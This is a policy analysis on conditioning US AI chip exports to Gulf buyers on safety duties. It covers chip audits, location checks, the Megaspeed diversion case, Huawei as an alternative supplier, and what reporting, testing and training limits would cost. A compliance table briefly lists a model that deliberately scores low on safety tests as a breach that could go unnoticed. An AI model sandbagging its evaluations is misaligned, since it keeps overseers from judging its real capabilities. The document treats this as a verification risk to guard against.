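BIS's basic tool is the end-use check, in which an export control officer visits a site to see whether the goods are there and who is using them. The *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill to station more officers abroad, describes the purpose as verifying that buyers use items in line with US license requirements. If a license required reports on large training runs, an officer could therefore ask for them on the same visit. BIS already has at least one officer in the UAE, according to the Federal Register.

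Officers should count individual chips by serial number, not just racks, and match them to the supplier's invoices. The count should include chips still in boxes. The Tom's Hardware article *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes smugglers who took chips out of servers after an inspection. It also reports an accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits, then shipped the chips onward. Officers therefore need to repeat their counts, sometimes without warning.

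Location checks can cover the time between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometers away. If the server is in Abu Dhabi, such a reply rules out China but not Iran. The check works only if the chip signs its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

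These methods show where the chips are. The best evidence of what the chips are doing is in the operator's records. Besides the rental bills, an auditor should read the job logs, which show how many chips worked together on one task.

The host government can also read the electricity meter, but this is less useful at a large site. If 35,000 chips draw 100 megawatts, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 79 gigawatt-hours. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could use 22 times that in a year. The meter could show that a small site had not trained a frontier model, but at Stargate the run would look like ordinary electricity use.

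To find out what a model can do, an evaluator needs access to the model and the raw logs of the developer's tests. The evaluator should also record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to check whether the developer released the same model it tested. Export control officers trace goods and buyers, so CAISI or an approved outside evaluator would have to do this work.

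| Obligation | Evidence of compliance | Who has it | Breach that could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large run | Bills, job logs and declarations of earlier computation | Operator and developer | A run split between sites, or between customers with no visible link |
| Testing | Raw test logs, fingerprint of the weights, repeated tests | Developer and evaluator | A model that deliberately scores low, or a bad result the developer left out |
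| Incident reporting | Security logs, suspended accounts, complaints from victims | Developer, operator and victims | A theft nobody noticed, or misuse of a downloaded model |
| Limit on training | Total computation and test results at each checkpoint | Operator and developer | Undeclared distillation from another company's model |
| Pause after a bad result | Job logs showing that training stopped | Operator | Training that continues elsewhere from a copy |

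Incident reporting is the hardest of these to check, because an empty report could mean that nothing happened or that the company hid something. Officials can compare a company's reports with what they hear from victims, foreign police and other AI companies. If American investigators trace two attacks to a model whose developer reported none, they have a reason to ask the developer for its logs.

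### BIS's staff and enforcement record

BIS would struggle to take on this work with its present staff. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The increases requested in Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) would take the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, its officials overseas from 25 to 65, and its budget from $122 million to $301 million.

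Overseas staffing has apparently grown already. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, though the two figures may count different jobs. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and BIS relied on computer systems developed in 2006 and 2008. Kessler also asked for 38 positions to add engineers and other specialists to the licensing unit, but did not mention anyone to evaluate AI models.

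Kessler said the penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Recent cases include a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and a $95 million penalty on Cadence over chip design software. Both are American companies, which BIS can penalize more easily than foreign ones. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. However, some former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

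### What happened with Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Between its launch in 2023 and late 2025, it imported 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to customs records cited in a news report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of these when they visited Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the chips in storage accounted for the rest.

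Other visits raised more doubts. US Senator Cotton (2025) cited a press report that American officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about similar boxes. He said Nvidia's visits had found no evidence of diversion, but its staff got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026).

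Indonesian police searched the premises of a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier this year at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no chips, according to an unnamed official cited in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The official said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone on to China.

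Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and there were no reports of criminal charges against it by late November. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later, on November 23, 2026. Even then, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. About two years into the investigation, the public still has no reliable count of Megaspeed's chips. The company has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of them, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

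The case also matters for model safety. If 60,000 of those Blackwell chips are missing and each is as fast as a GB300, a single cluster of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days, and no operator would file a notice.

Gulf sites should be easier to monitor than Megaspeed's, because most of the planned Emirati chips would go to a few very large sites with well-known tenants, while Megaspeed's chips were spread across several countries. But American officials would still need the host government's cooperation, and even an officer in Abu Dhabi couldn't enter a G42 building if the UAE refused. In the Megaspeed case, Singaporean police joined the inspection and Indonesian police carried out the search in Jakarta.

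### Penalties before and after delivery

Before delivery, BIS can stop a shipment by sending the supplier a letter. Once the chips are installed, a letter can't stop them from running, and BIS can mainly threaten to restrict future purchases.

| Measure | Effect on new chips | Effect on installed chips | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged shipments | Strong | None | No further hold after the last shipment, unless the buyer wants more |
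| Expiring approval | Strong near the date | None | Too large a step for a small breach |
| Removal from the approved list | Strong, since every purchase then needs a license | Little | No help against a buyer that has all the chips it wants |
| Withheld parts and software | Weak | Grows as parts fail and software ages | Unpatched servers make weights easier to steal |
| Entity List | Very strong, and covers all goods under the EAR | Indirect, through suppliers and landlords | Also harms American companies at the site |

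BIS can let G42's and Core42's approvals expire in April 2027 without taking any action. Removing a company from the list or blacklisting it requires officials to act against a partner, which they may put off.

Withholding spare parts and software is the only measure in the table that directly degrades installed chips. It works slowly, because an operator can stockpile parts or take them from idle servers. A ban on security updates would also undermine the deal's purpose by making model weights easier to steal. BIS should limit any such measure to performance upgrades and replacement chips.

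Blacklisting can hurt a company even after it has its chips. The data center company DayOne cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit after BIS listed it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reported that another landlord, Bridge Data Centers, had ended its contract with Megaspeed and given the 68.4 megawatts of power to a different customer. Pressure from landlords would not work against G42, whose landlord is its own subsidiary, Khazna. Blacklisting G42 would also disrupt OpenAI and Microsoft, so G42 might doubt that Washington would do it over a missing test report.

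Fines are a weak substitute for withholding chips. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* gives the maximum fine as about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, and quotes an official who considered these penalties too low to deter offenders. If a court decided that a late safety report was not part of any sale, only the $374,000 maximum might apply. Megaspeed's imports cost about $34,000 a chip on average, so withholding 30,000 chips would delay a purchase of roughly $1 billion.

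### A shipment schedule tied to safety reports

Suppose Humain wants 100,000 GB300s over 18 months. BIS could license them in four shipments, with a safety report due one month before each of the last three. The table assumes the same chip speed and 40 percent efficiency as before.

| Month | Shipment | Total installed | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | What BIS needs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
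| 0 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 154 days | Safety duties in customer contracts; a trial of the reporting channel |
| 6 | 22,500 | 30,000 | 39 days | First report and a full count by serial number |
| 12 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 19 days | Second report and an unannounced visit |
| 18 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 12 days | Third report and an outside audit of any required model tests |

The first shipment is small so that Humain can't finish a frontier-scale run before its first report, which is due after about 150 days. If the first shipment were 25,000 chips, Humain could finish one in 46 days. From the second shipment onward, a customer could complete such a run between reports, so the schedule can't replace the 30 days' notice before large runs.

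Each report should list the large training runs, tests and incidents since the previous report, and account for the site's chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). BIS would check the chip count, and CAISI would review the test results.

Imagine that in month 8 a customer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 25 days, and Humain files no notice. The run takes 12 million chip-hours and reaches about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the 10²⁵ threshold for notice and testing. In the five months between the second shipment and the next report, the site has 108 million chip-hours available. Humain accounts for 96 million of them in its report, and the auditor asks about the missing 12 million.

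If Humain says those chips were idle, the electricity readings will show otherwise, because busy chips draw far more power. If it says they were answering questions from the public, the auditor can't check that from the meter and will need the job logs and the customer's bill. BIS holds the third shipment until Humain has explained the gap and the customer has tested its model.

The response should be proportionate to the breach. If a report is late, BIS could delay the next shipment by the same number of days. If Humain were to fake the logs, BIS could cancel the remaining shipments. BIS should judge whether a report is honest, complete and on time, not whether it contains incidents, because an operator that gets its chips only after six months without incidents will learn to leave incidents out of its reports.

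The fourth shipment is the largest, so 40 percent of the chips remain undelivered until month 18. After that, BIS's leverage would depend on Humain wanting replacements and newer chips. The reports should therefore continue, and BIS should consider them whenever Humain applies for another license.

BIS could write this schedule into Humain's licenses. The UAE list has no limit on quantity, so BIS would first have to change G42's and Core42's entries to approve a stated number of chips at a time. The American companies' entries would need the same change, or the UAE could fairly complain that only its own companies had to qualify for each new shipment.

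### Secrecy and sudden cutoff

A host government has good reason to dislike American inspectors in buildings that hold its ministries' data, but most of the checks don't require inspectors to see that data. They need serial numbers, job sizes and running times, but not the customer's files or what users typed. Detailed logs can stay in the country with an auditor both governments trust. Each month the operator could send Washington only a cryptographic hash of the logs, which would expose any later change without revealing what the logs contain.

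Compliance is harder to check for military computing. The UAE could tell Washington how many chips its armed forces hold without disclosing what the chips are used for, and that total would include any chips moved from a commercial site. But a training run inside a military site could still stay hidden. Washington would probably have to accept that risk or limit the number of chips there.

Hosts also fear losing chips in an unrelated dispute. The suspension of the British technology deal gives them obvious reason to worry. So do the seven additions to the Entity List in November, because BIS acted on risk and did not have to give notice. One of the listed companies is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary, and Alibaba says it never diverted restricted chips.

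The agreement can reduce this fear by limiting the grounds for delay and giving the operator time to correct mistakes:

> The operator shall file a safety report 30 days before each scheduled shipment. The United States shall allow the shipment on time unless the report is missing, incomplete or false, or the operator has breached another duty in this agreement. It shall state any objection in writing, and the operator shall have 30 days to correct the problem before the United States cancels a shipment or withdraws an approval. This correction period does not apply to diversion, a concealed training run or a concealed theft of weights. The United States shall not delay a shipment because of a dispute on another subject. Security updates for installed chips shall continue during any dispute.

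If BIS put the operator on the Entity List, it would have to authorize the security updates separately, because a listing like Megaspeed's also covers software.

The UAE would still have to trust Washington, since BIS can amend its rules and an executive agreement cannot stop Congress from changing the law. The UAE might therefore ask to store the next shipment in Abu Dhabi under a joint seal. The chips would then be within its reach if relations soured, which would reduce Washington's leverage. A compromise would be to store only spare parts there, enough to keep the installed chips running for a year.

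## Judging how far Chinese chips and cloud services limit US demands

Withholding chips is only a useful penalty if the buyer can't replace them. Gulf companies that want to train large models still have poor alternatives if they refuse the US terms. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and its few known offers abroad have been small. A government that only wants to run existing models has better alternatives, but a safety duty aimed at frontier training would hardly affect that government.

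### What Huawei has offered and delivered

Huawei has been trying to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad since at least 2025. That year it offered Gulf and Southeast Asian customers only about 2,000 chips in total, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). It offered its second-best model because it could not make enough of the better one, the Ascend 910C. By late August 2026 it had not completed a sale.

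Huawei made Egypt a stronger offer that month, bidding to build data centers for the government within 12 months with 1,408 of its newest 950-series chips for training and another 600 for inference. A 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so the order would equal at most about 1,000 H100s, or 400 GB300s. The Commerce Department had already approved nearly 90 times that much computing power for G42.

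The State Department responded to Huawei's bid in Egypt by trying to assemble a rival one from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in early September, and Egypt and China agreed to expand cooperation on AI. But *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reported that the big technology deal went to the American side. *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (Estado de Minas, 2026), an AFP story, put the planned data center with Nvidia at $1 billion. Huawei's bid still seems to have helped Egypt by prompting the American offer.

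Malaysia may be the first government to openly choose Huawei. It was leaning toward Huawei's 910C chip for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). By early September, it had not signed a deal or decided how many chips to buy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of Huawei's own data centers cost $6.4 billion for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. At that rate, Malaysia's whole budget would buy the equivalent of about 6,000 H100s.

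Two months later, BIS imposed license requirements on advanced chips for Malaysia. If licenses are slow to arrive, Huawei's offer will look better than it did in September. Huawei is also considering Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

### Huawei's output and performance

Epoch AI estimated what the two companies will produce in 2026 and compared their flagship chips.

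| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Flagship chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

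Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Huawei has relied on smuggling and on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch expects to run out this year. Chinese factories will supply enough memory for only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

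These estimates have wide margins of error, but even at the top of Epoch's range for 2026, Huawei's share is only 6 percent. The gap per chip will also grow before it shrinks. Huawei does not expect to have a chip close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, until late 2028.

China has little computing to spare for Abu Dhabi, because Chinese buyers will want most of what Huawei can make. The Star's *Chinese AI chips to capture 88% of home market by 2028* (2026) took its headline forecast from the bank UBS, which expects access to manufacturing capacity to be the main advantage among chipmakers for the next year or two. Chinese companies also rent a lot of computing abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the amount at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year, which is more than Huawei's entire output.

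The largest sites show the same gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of rooftop cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, then used chip sales to work out what was probably inside. They estimated that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, with the total computing power of 81,000 H100s, though the true total could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

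Counting each GB300 as 2.5 H100s, as before, G42's 35,000 GB300s would provide slightly more computing power than the whole Horinger site and use much less electricity. Horinger draws about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300s would draw 100 megawatts, which is a little over 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Gulf states have cheap energy and could tolerate the difference better than most buyers, but they would still need to build nearly twice the power supply to do the same work with chips like Horinger's.

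### Running models and training them

Huawei's chips are more competitive for inference than for training. When a model generates an answer, memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed, and by Epoch's figures Huawei's 950DT offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

DeepSeek already uses Huawei's chips this way. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that on December 1 the company published the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on them. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), the model typically begins answering in 277 milliseconds on Ascend 950DT chips and produces about 138 tokens a second for each user, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens. DeepSeek says this setup handles large-scale user traffic. Those speeds are good for a commercial service, and other companies can now copy the code.

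Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, which depends heavily on the software that coordinates them. Epoch considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Shan and Patel (2026) are more impressed in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, where they call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei technology by 2028, or even 2027. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs.

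Large-scale training on Chinese hardware is becoming possible for companies with excellent engineers. DeepSeek's own staff had to write much of the software that makes Huawei's Ascend chips useful to it. Humain and G42 would have to hire engineers who can do this or borrow them from Huawei, and the UAE is already short of AI specialists.

### Renting from Chinese clouds

Chinese cloud companies are well established in the Gulf. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centers there over nearly a decade, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Warner (2026) reported in *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* that ByteDance and Tencent announced new investments in the country at a technology conference in Riyadh.

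These companies can replace Microsoft or Amazon for storage, websites and ordinary business software. They are much weaker substitutes for large AI clusters because they face the same shortage of chips. The US still requires a license for advanced chips going to Saudi Arabia, so Tencent can't fill a building in Riyadh with advanced Nvidia chips without one. It could install Huawei's Ascend chips there if Huawei had enough to sell, or let Saudi customers use computers in China.

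A customer that trained a model in China would have to keep its data and unfinished weights under Chinese jurisdiction. A Gulf state that resents the idea of American inspectors would be unlikely to find that reassuring. Chinese cloud providers would also have to turn away domestic customers to free up a large cluster.

Washington has some control over how long this shortage lasts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China could then build data centers around the world that compete with American ones. BIS has allowed case-by-case sales of chips in this class since January. If it approved them in large numbers, it would improve the Chinese alternative for the Gulf buyers it wants to bind.

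### Downloading Chinese models

Open-weight models are the easiest Chinese product to obtain, because a buyer can download one in an afternoon without a shipment or a BIS license. The Week argues that a US strategy built on chips may struggle to counter cheap, powerful models of this kind.

A downloaded model can replace an American one and spare a government the cost of training its own, but it still needs chips to run. If Humain refused a testing duty and lost its next shipment, it could still download the best Chinese model but would have fewer chips to run it on.

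Open weights matter most when combined with a modest amount of Chinese hardware. A ministry could buy a thousand or so Ascend chips, download DeepSeek's model and the code that runs it, and have a working AI service with no American supplier. That would satisfy many governments, but not MBZUAI, which wants to build its own models. Even so, MBZUAI could save a great deal of computation by starting from a Chinese model.

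Downloadable models also make a limit on training easier to accept. A state that agreed not to train above a threshold could still download new Chinese models a few months behind the frontier and adapt them to Arabic. The adapted models might need testing under the clause proposed earlier, but they would be allowed.

### What a buyer risks by choosing China

Malaysia is considering Ascend 910C chips, although the Trump administration warned in 2025 that using them anywhere could violate US export regulations. Stan (2026) points out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that Washington is claiming power over a sale between two other countries, and that no government has yet tested the claim by openly refusing to comply. A person familiar with the Malaysian government's discussions, cited by Сизов (2026) in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту,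 попри попередження США*, said the government regards the choice as purely commercial.

Losing American supply would worry a Gulf company more than a fine. Hancock reported that Humain's October agreement with Nvidia covers about 27,000 processors. If they are as fast as GB300s, they equal roughly 67,000 H100s. An Ascend order the size of Egypt's would add about 1,000 to that total and could put the Nvidia processors at risk. G42 has even more to lose, because it gave up its Huawei ties to work with Microsoft and now needs BIS to renew its approval in April.

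Beijing may make its own technology harder to buy, too. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, app or programming interface. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

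China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, so the draft is not an embargo. It would affect the three substitutes unevenly. Models that anyone can already download would stay available, but a Chinese company might need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model or a large cluster in Riyadh. A Gulf buyer that switched away from American technology to avoid export licensing could end up applying for Chinese licenses instead.

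### Whether China sets safety terms of its own

China does not appear to ask foreign buyers for frontier safety commitments. The reported terms of Huawei's bid in Egypt concern chips and a construction schedule. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a Chinese model used by a Saudi ministry. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT license, which lets anyone modify and resell it and requires no safety tests.

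The export draft could change this. The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among the draft's aims, and a licensing system would let officials attach conditions to overseas deployments. Licensing would not by itself require anyone to test for biological weapons capability or report an incident. For now, a buyer that objects to such duties in principle can avoid them by choosing Chinese technology, although it may have to accept political conditions that neither government publishes.

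### Hedges that don't involve China

Gulf states can also spread their money among Western partners. In May 2025 Abu Dhabi's MGX, the French developer Mistral, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and Nvidia announced plans for a 1.4-gigawatt AI campus near Paris. MGX could get computing capacity there without depending on Gulf security or the renewal of G42's approval.

The French campus is a useful hedge against a dispute over chips in Abu Dhabi, but it offers little protection from US pressure because it would run on Nvidia hardware. BIS could extend a safety end-use control to France. Any developer that trained a model in France and sold it in Europe would also have to follow the EU AI Act, which already requires more than the minimal clause would.

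G42 has also looked for alternatives to Nvidia. Most of the obvious ones, such as AMD and Cerebras, are American companies under the same export rules. Buying from them would protect G42 against the turmoil at Nvidia, but BIS's export controls would still apply.

### Which buyers could walk away

Opponents of strict terms argue that each new demand pushes partners toward China, which asks for less. Malaysia is their best example, because it was considering Huawei even after an explicit American warning. The usual reply is that China can't supply enough chips to replace what a partner would lose. That reply is stronger for buyers who need more chips.

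| Buyer | Computing wanted, in H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Could Chinese supply replace US chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: a government cloud like the one Huawei offered Egypt | 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes, at least for running models |
| Medium: the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 or Humain | 87,500 | 10% | Only in part, and only if Beijing gave the buyer priority |
| Frontier: the 500,000 chips a year reported for the UAE | 1.25 million | 142% | No |

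For a small buyer, the evidence favors the opponents. Huawei can spare 2,000 chips, and DeepSeek has shown that Huawei's Ascend chips can serve a good model to the public. A small buyer can therefore credibly threaten to switch to Chinese chips, but Egypt's choice of the American side shows that it won't necessarily do so.

The medium buyer is the hardest case to judge. Huawei would have to supply a single Gulf company with about a tenth of everything it makes, while Chinese customers are short of chips. Beijing might still consider a partial replacement worthwhile if it won over Saudi Arabia. Suppose Humain received 50,000 Ascend 950s, about 3 percent of this year's production. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed for Nvidia's chips, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just under four months, though Huawei's weaker software would probably make it slower. China could therefore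 do more for one favored customer than national totals indicate, but Huawei is not known to have offered anything close to that many chips abroad.

The reply is convincing at the frontier. A year of the chips reported for the UAE would exceed Huawei's whole output, and the computing power needed to stay at the frontier keeps growing. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would be close to 5 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, when Epoch expects Horinger to have 141,000.

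The buyers with the best Chinese alternative are those a frontier safety duty would affect least. Egypt's 2,008 Ascend chips would need to run without interruption for more than nine months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the lowest threshold proposed so far. A government that used them to answer questions from the public would never have to file a notice. Humain and G42 might have to, but they would struggle most to replace American chips. Negotiators should therefore state the threshold at the start of the talks, so that small buyers don't turn to Huawei to avoid a duty that would never apply to them.

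## Estimating what a condition would cost the deal

On the assumptions below, a duty to report large training runs and incidents would cost a 100-megawatt Gulf data center less than 1 percent of its value. A testing duty could cost about 4 percent, mainly by delaying new models, and a limit on training could cost about 9 percent. A buyer with no better source of chips should accept any of these on financial grounds. It might still refuse, as Saudi Arabia did when asked to give up uranium enrichment in a nuclear deal. The UAE gave up enrichment in 2009, but Saudi Arabia held out for more than a decade and got softer terms.

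### When each side would accept

A recipient should accept a safety duty if:

V − C > O

V is the value of the American chips to the recipient, C is the cost of the duty, and O is the value of its outside option, meaning what it could get elsewhere if it refused. The United States should ask for the duty if:

S > G

S is the value of the added safety, and G is what Washington gives up elsewhere in the deal to get it, such as promised investment or a strict term on diversion.

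The outside option depends on what happens after a refusal. Humain needs a license for its next shipment, so if it refused, it might have to rely on the few chips Huawei can spare. G42 is in a stronger position because it already receives chips without a license. If it turned down a safety duty today, it could still buy as many American chips as it wanted, so O would equal V and G42 would have no financial reason to accept a duty that cost it anything. This changes when its approval expires in April 2027, but only if G42 believes BIS would let it lapse.

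American companies also have to accept the terms, and their alternative is to build at home. A duty that Abu Dhabi would tolerate could still lead Microsoft or OpenAI to build in Texas instead.

### The price of delay

A data center earns nothing until it is running, so delay is expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI site in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. It estimated that a US site would be worth about $10 billion over its life and earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity.

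| Delay in opening a US site | Value lost |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million |
| 6 months | $353 million |
| 1 year | $543 million |
| 18 months | $877 million |

A three-month delay costs about $2 million a day, more than five times the $374,000 maximum fine that might apply to a late safety report. This estimate is based on customers paying $10 an hour for each chip and using the chips 70 percent of the time. If rental prices fell, delay would cost less.

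The UAE has already put up with long delays. The Star reported that BIS issued the first licenses nearly five months after the May 2025 deal, when some Emirati officials were frustrated with the pace. G42 waited until November for approval of its 35,000 chips. If a finished 100-megawatt building had stood empty for those six months, the wait would have cost about $350 million. The real cost was probably lower, because the first part of Stargate UAE was not due to open until 2026 and there would have been no place to run many of the chips before then. Still, the UAE stayed in the deal, which suggests that it valued American chips well above its alternatives.

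Before the war with Iran made Gulf sites less attractive to American companies, Phillips-Robins and colleagues valued a UAE site 3.5 percent above a US one, largely because developers could open it in about 22 months rather than 24. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found similar total costs in the two countries, but did not account for differences in how quickly large sites can connect to the grid. The UAE's advantage therefore seems to come from speed, and a safety duty that delayed a site's opening by a few months would remove that advantage.

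| Scenario for a UAE site | Assumptions | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|
| No war | Usual construction times | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6-month delay; construction and other non-computing costs up 10%; insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 12-month delay; the same costs up 20%; insurance at 1% a year | 7.8% lower |

On a $10 billion site, the short war would cost about $520 million and the prolonged one about $1.1 billion. The short-war scenario already looks optimistic. Just Security reports that by July a ceasefire had collapsed and Iranian missiles had again hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain. Insurance may also cost more than the model assumes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 million for $100 million of war coverage. That 5% rate fits their prolonged scenario only if the owner insures about a fifth of the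 site.

The war lowers both V and O for a government that wants its computing at home, because a Chinese-equipped data center in Abu Dhabi would face the same missiles and port closures as an American-equipped one. It lowers only V for an American company that could use a data center in Texas instead. Washington therefore has to be more careful about adding costs for American tenants than for the UAE itself.

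### Costing three duties at a 100-megawatt site

Suppose one company operates a $10 billion site for twelve years and every year trains a model there that the testing duty covers. That is a demanding assumption for a Gulf developer. The cost figures for the duties are also assumptions, because most of the duties have no public price.

The reporting duty costs $2 million a year, which covers five staff at $300,000 each and $500,000 for record keeping. The testing duty costs twice as much.

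An outside evaluator charges $5 million to test each model. Running the tests is cheap, as AISI's cyber range showed, so most of the fee would pay for specialists, human volunteers and new tests. At $10 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $280 million in computing, so the fee adds less than 2 percent, but it would add about 18 percent to a run of 10²⁵ operations. Evaluators should therefore give smaller models inexpensive automated tests first and run the full set only on those that look dangerous.

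Testing also delays each release by 30 days. If a new model would raise the site's revenue by 10 percent, each delay costs the company about $20 million. This is much less than the cost of delaying the whole site, because the chips can do other work in the meantime.

Disclosure costs money if customers leave because they don't trust officials with their secrets. The example assumes the company loses 0.25 percent of revenue under a reporting duty and 0.5 percent under a testing duty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that 5 percent more revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5 percent. If lost revenue lowers the value at the same rate, each 1 percent lost costs about $170 million over the site's life.

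With a ceiling on training, the company loses customers who want to exceed it. If those customers would have provided a fifth of its revenue, and it finds others for three-quarters of the capacity they would have used, it loses 5 percent of its revenue, or about $850 million in value.

| Cost over twelve years, in millions of dollars | Reporting duty | Testing duty | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
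| Staff and records | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Test fees | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Delayed releases | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 43 | 85 | 43 |
| Lost training business | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Total | 67 | 433 | 917 |
| Share of the site's value | 0.7% | 4.3% | 9.2% |

The totals add up yearly costs without discounting later years, so they are somewhat too high compared with a valuation that discounts future income.

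Delay accounts for more than half of the $433 million cost of testing and is the easiest part to avoid. If the evaluator worked while the company was preparing the release anyway, the total would fall to $193 million. A developer that already runs the same tests at home would pay almost nothing extra if the deal accepted those results. For an American tenant, the UAE's advantage over a US site was worth about $350 million before the war. A separate testing regime at the full $433 million would have wiped that out, while a reporting duty would have used up less than a fifth of it.

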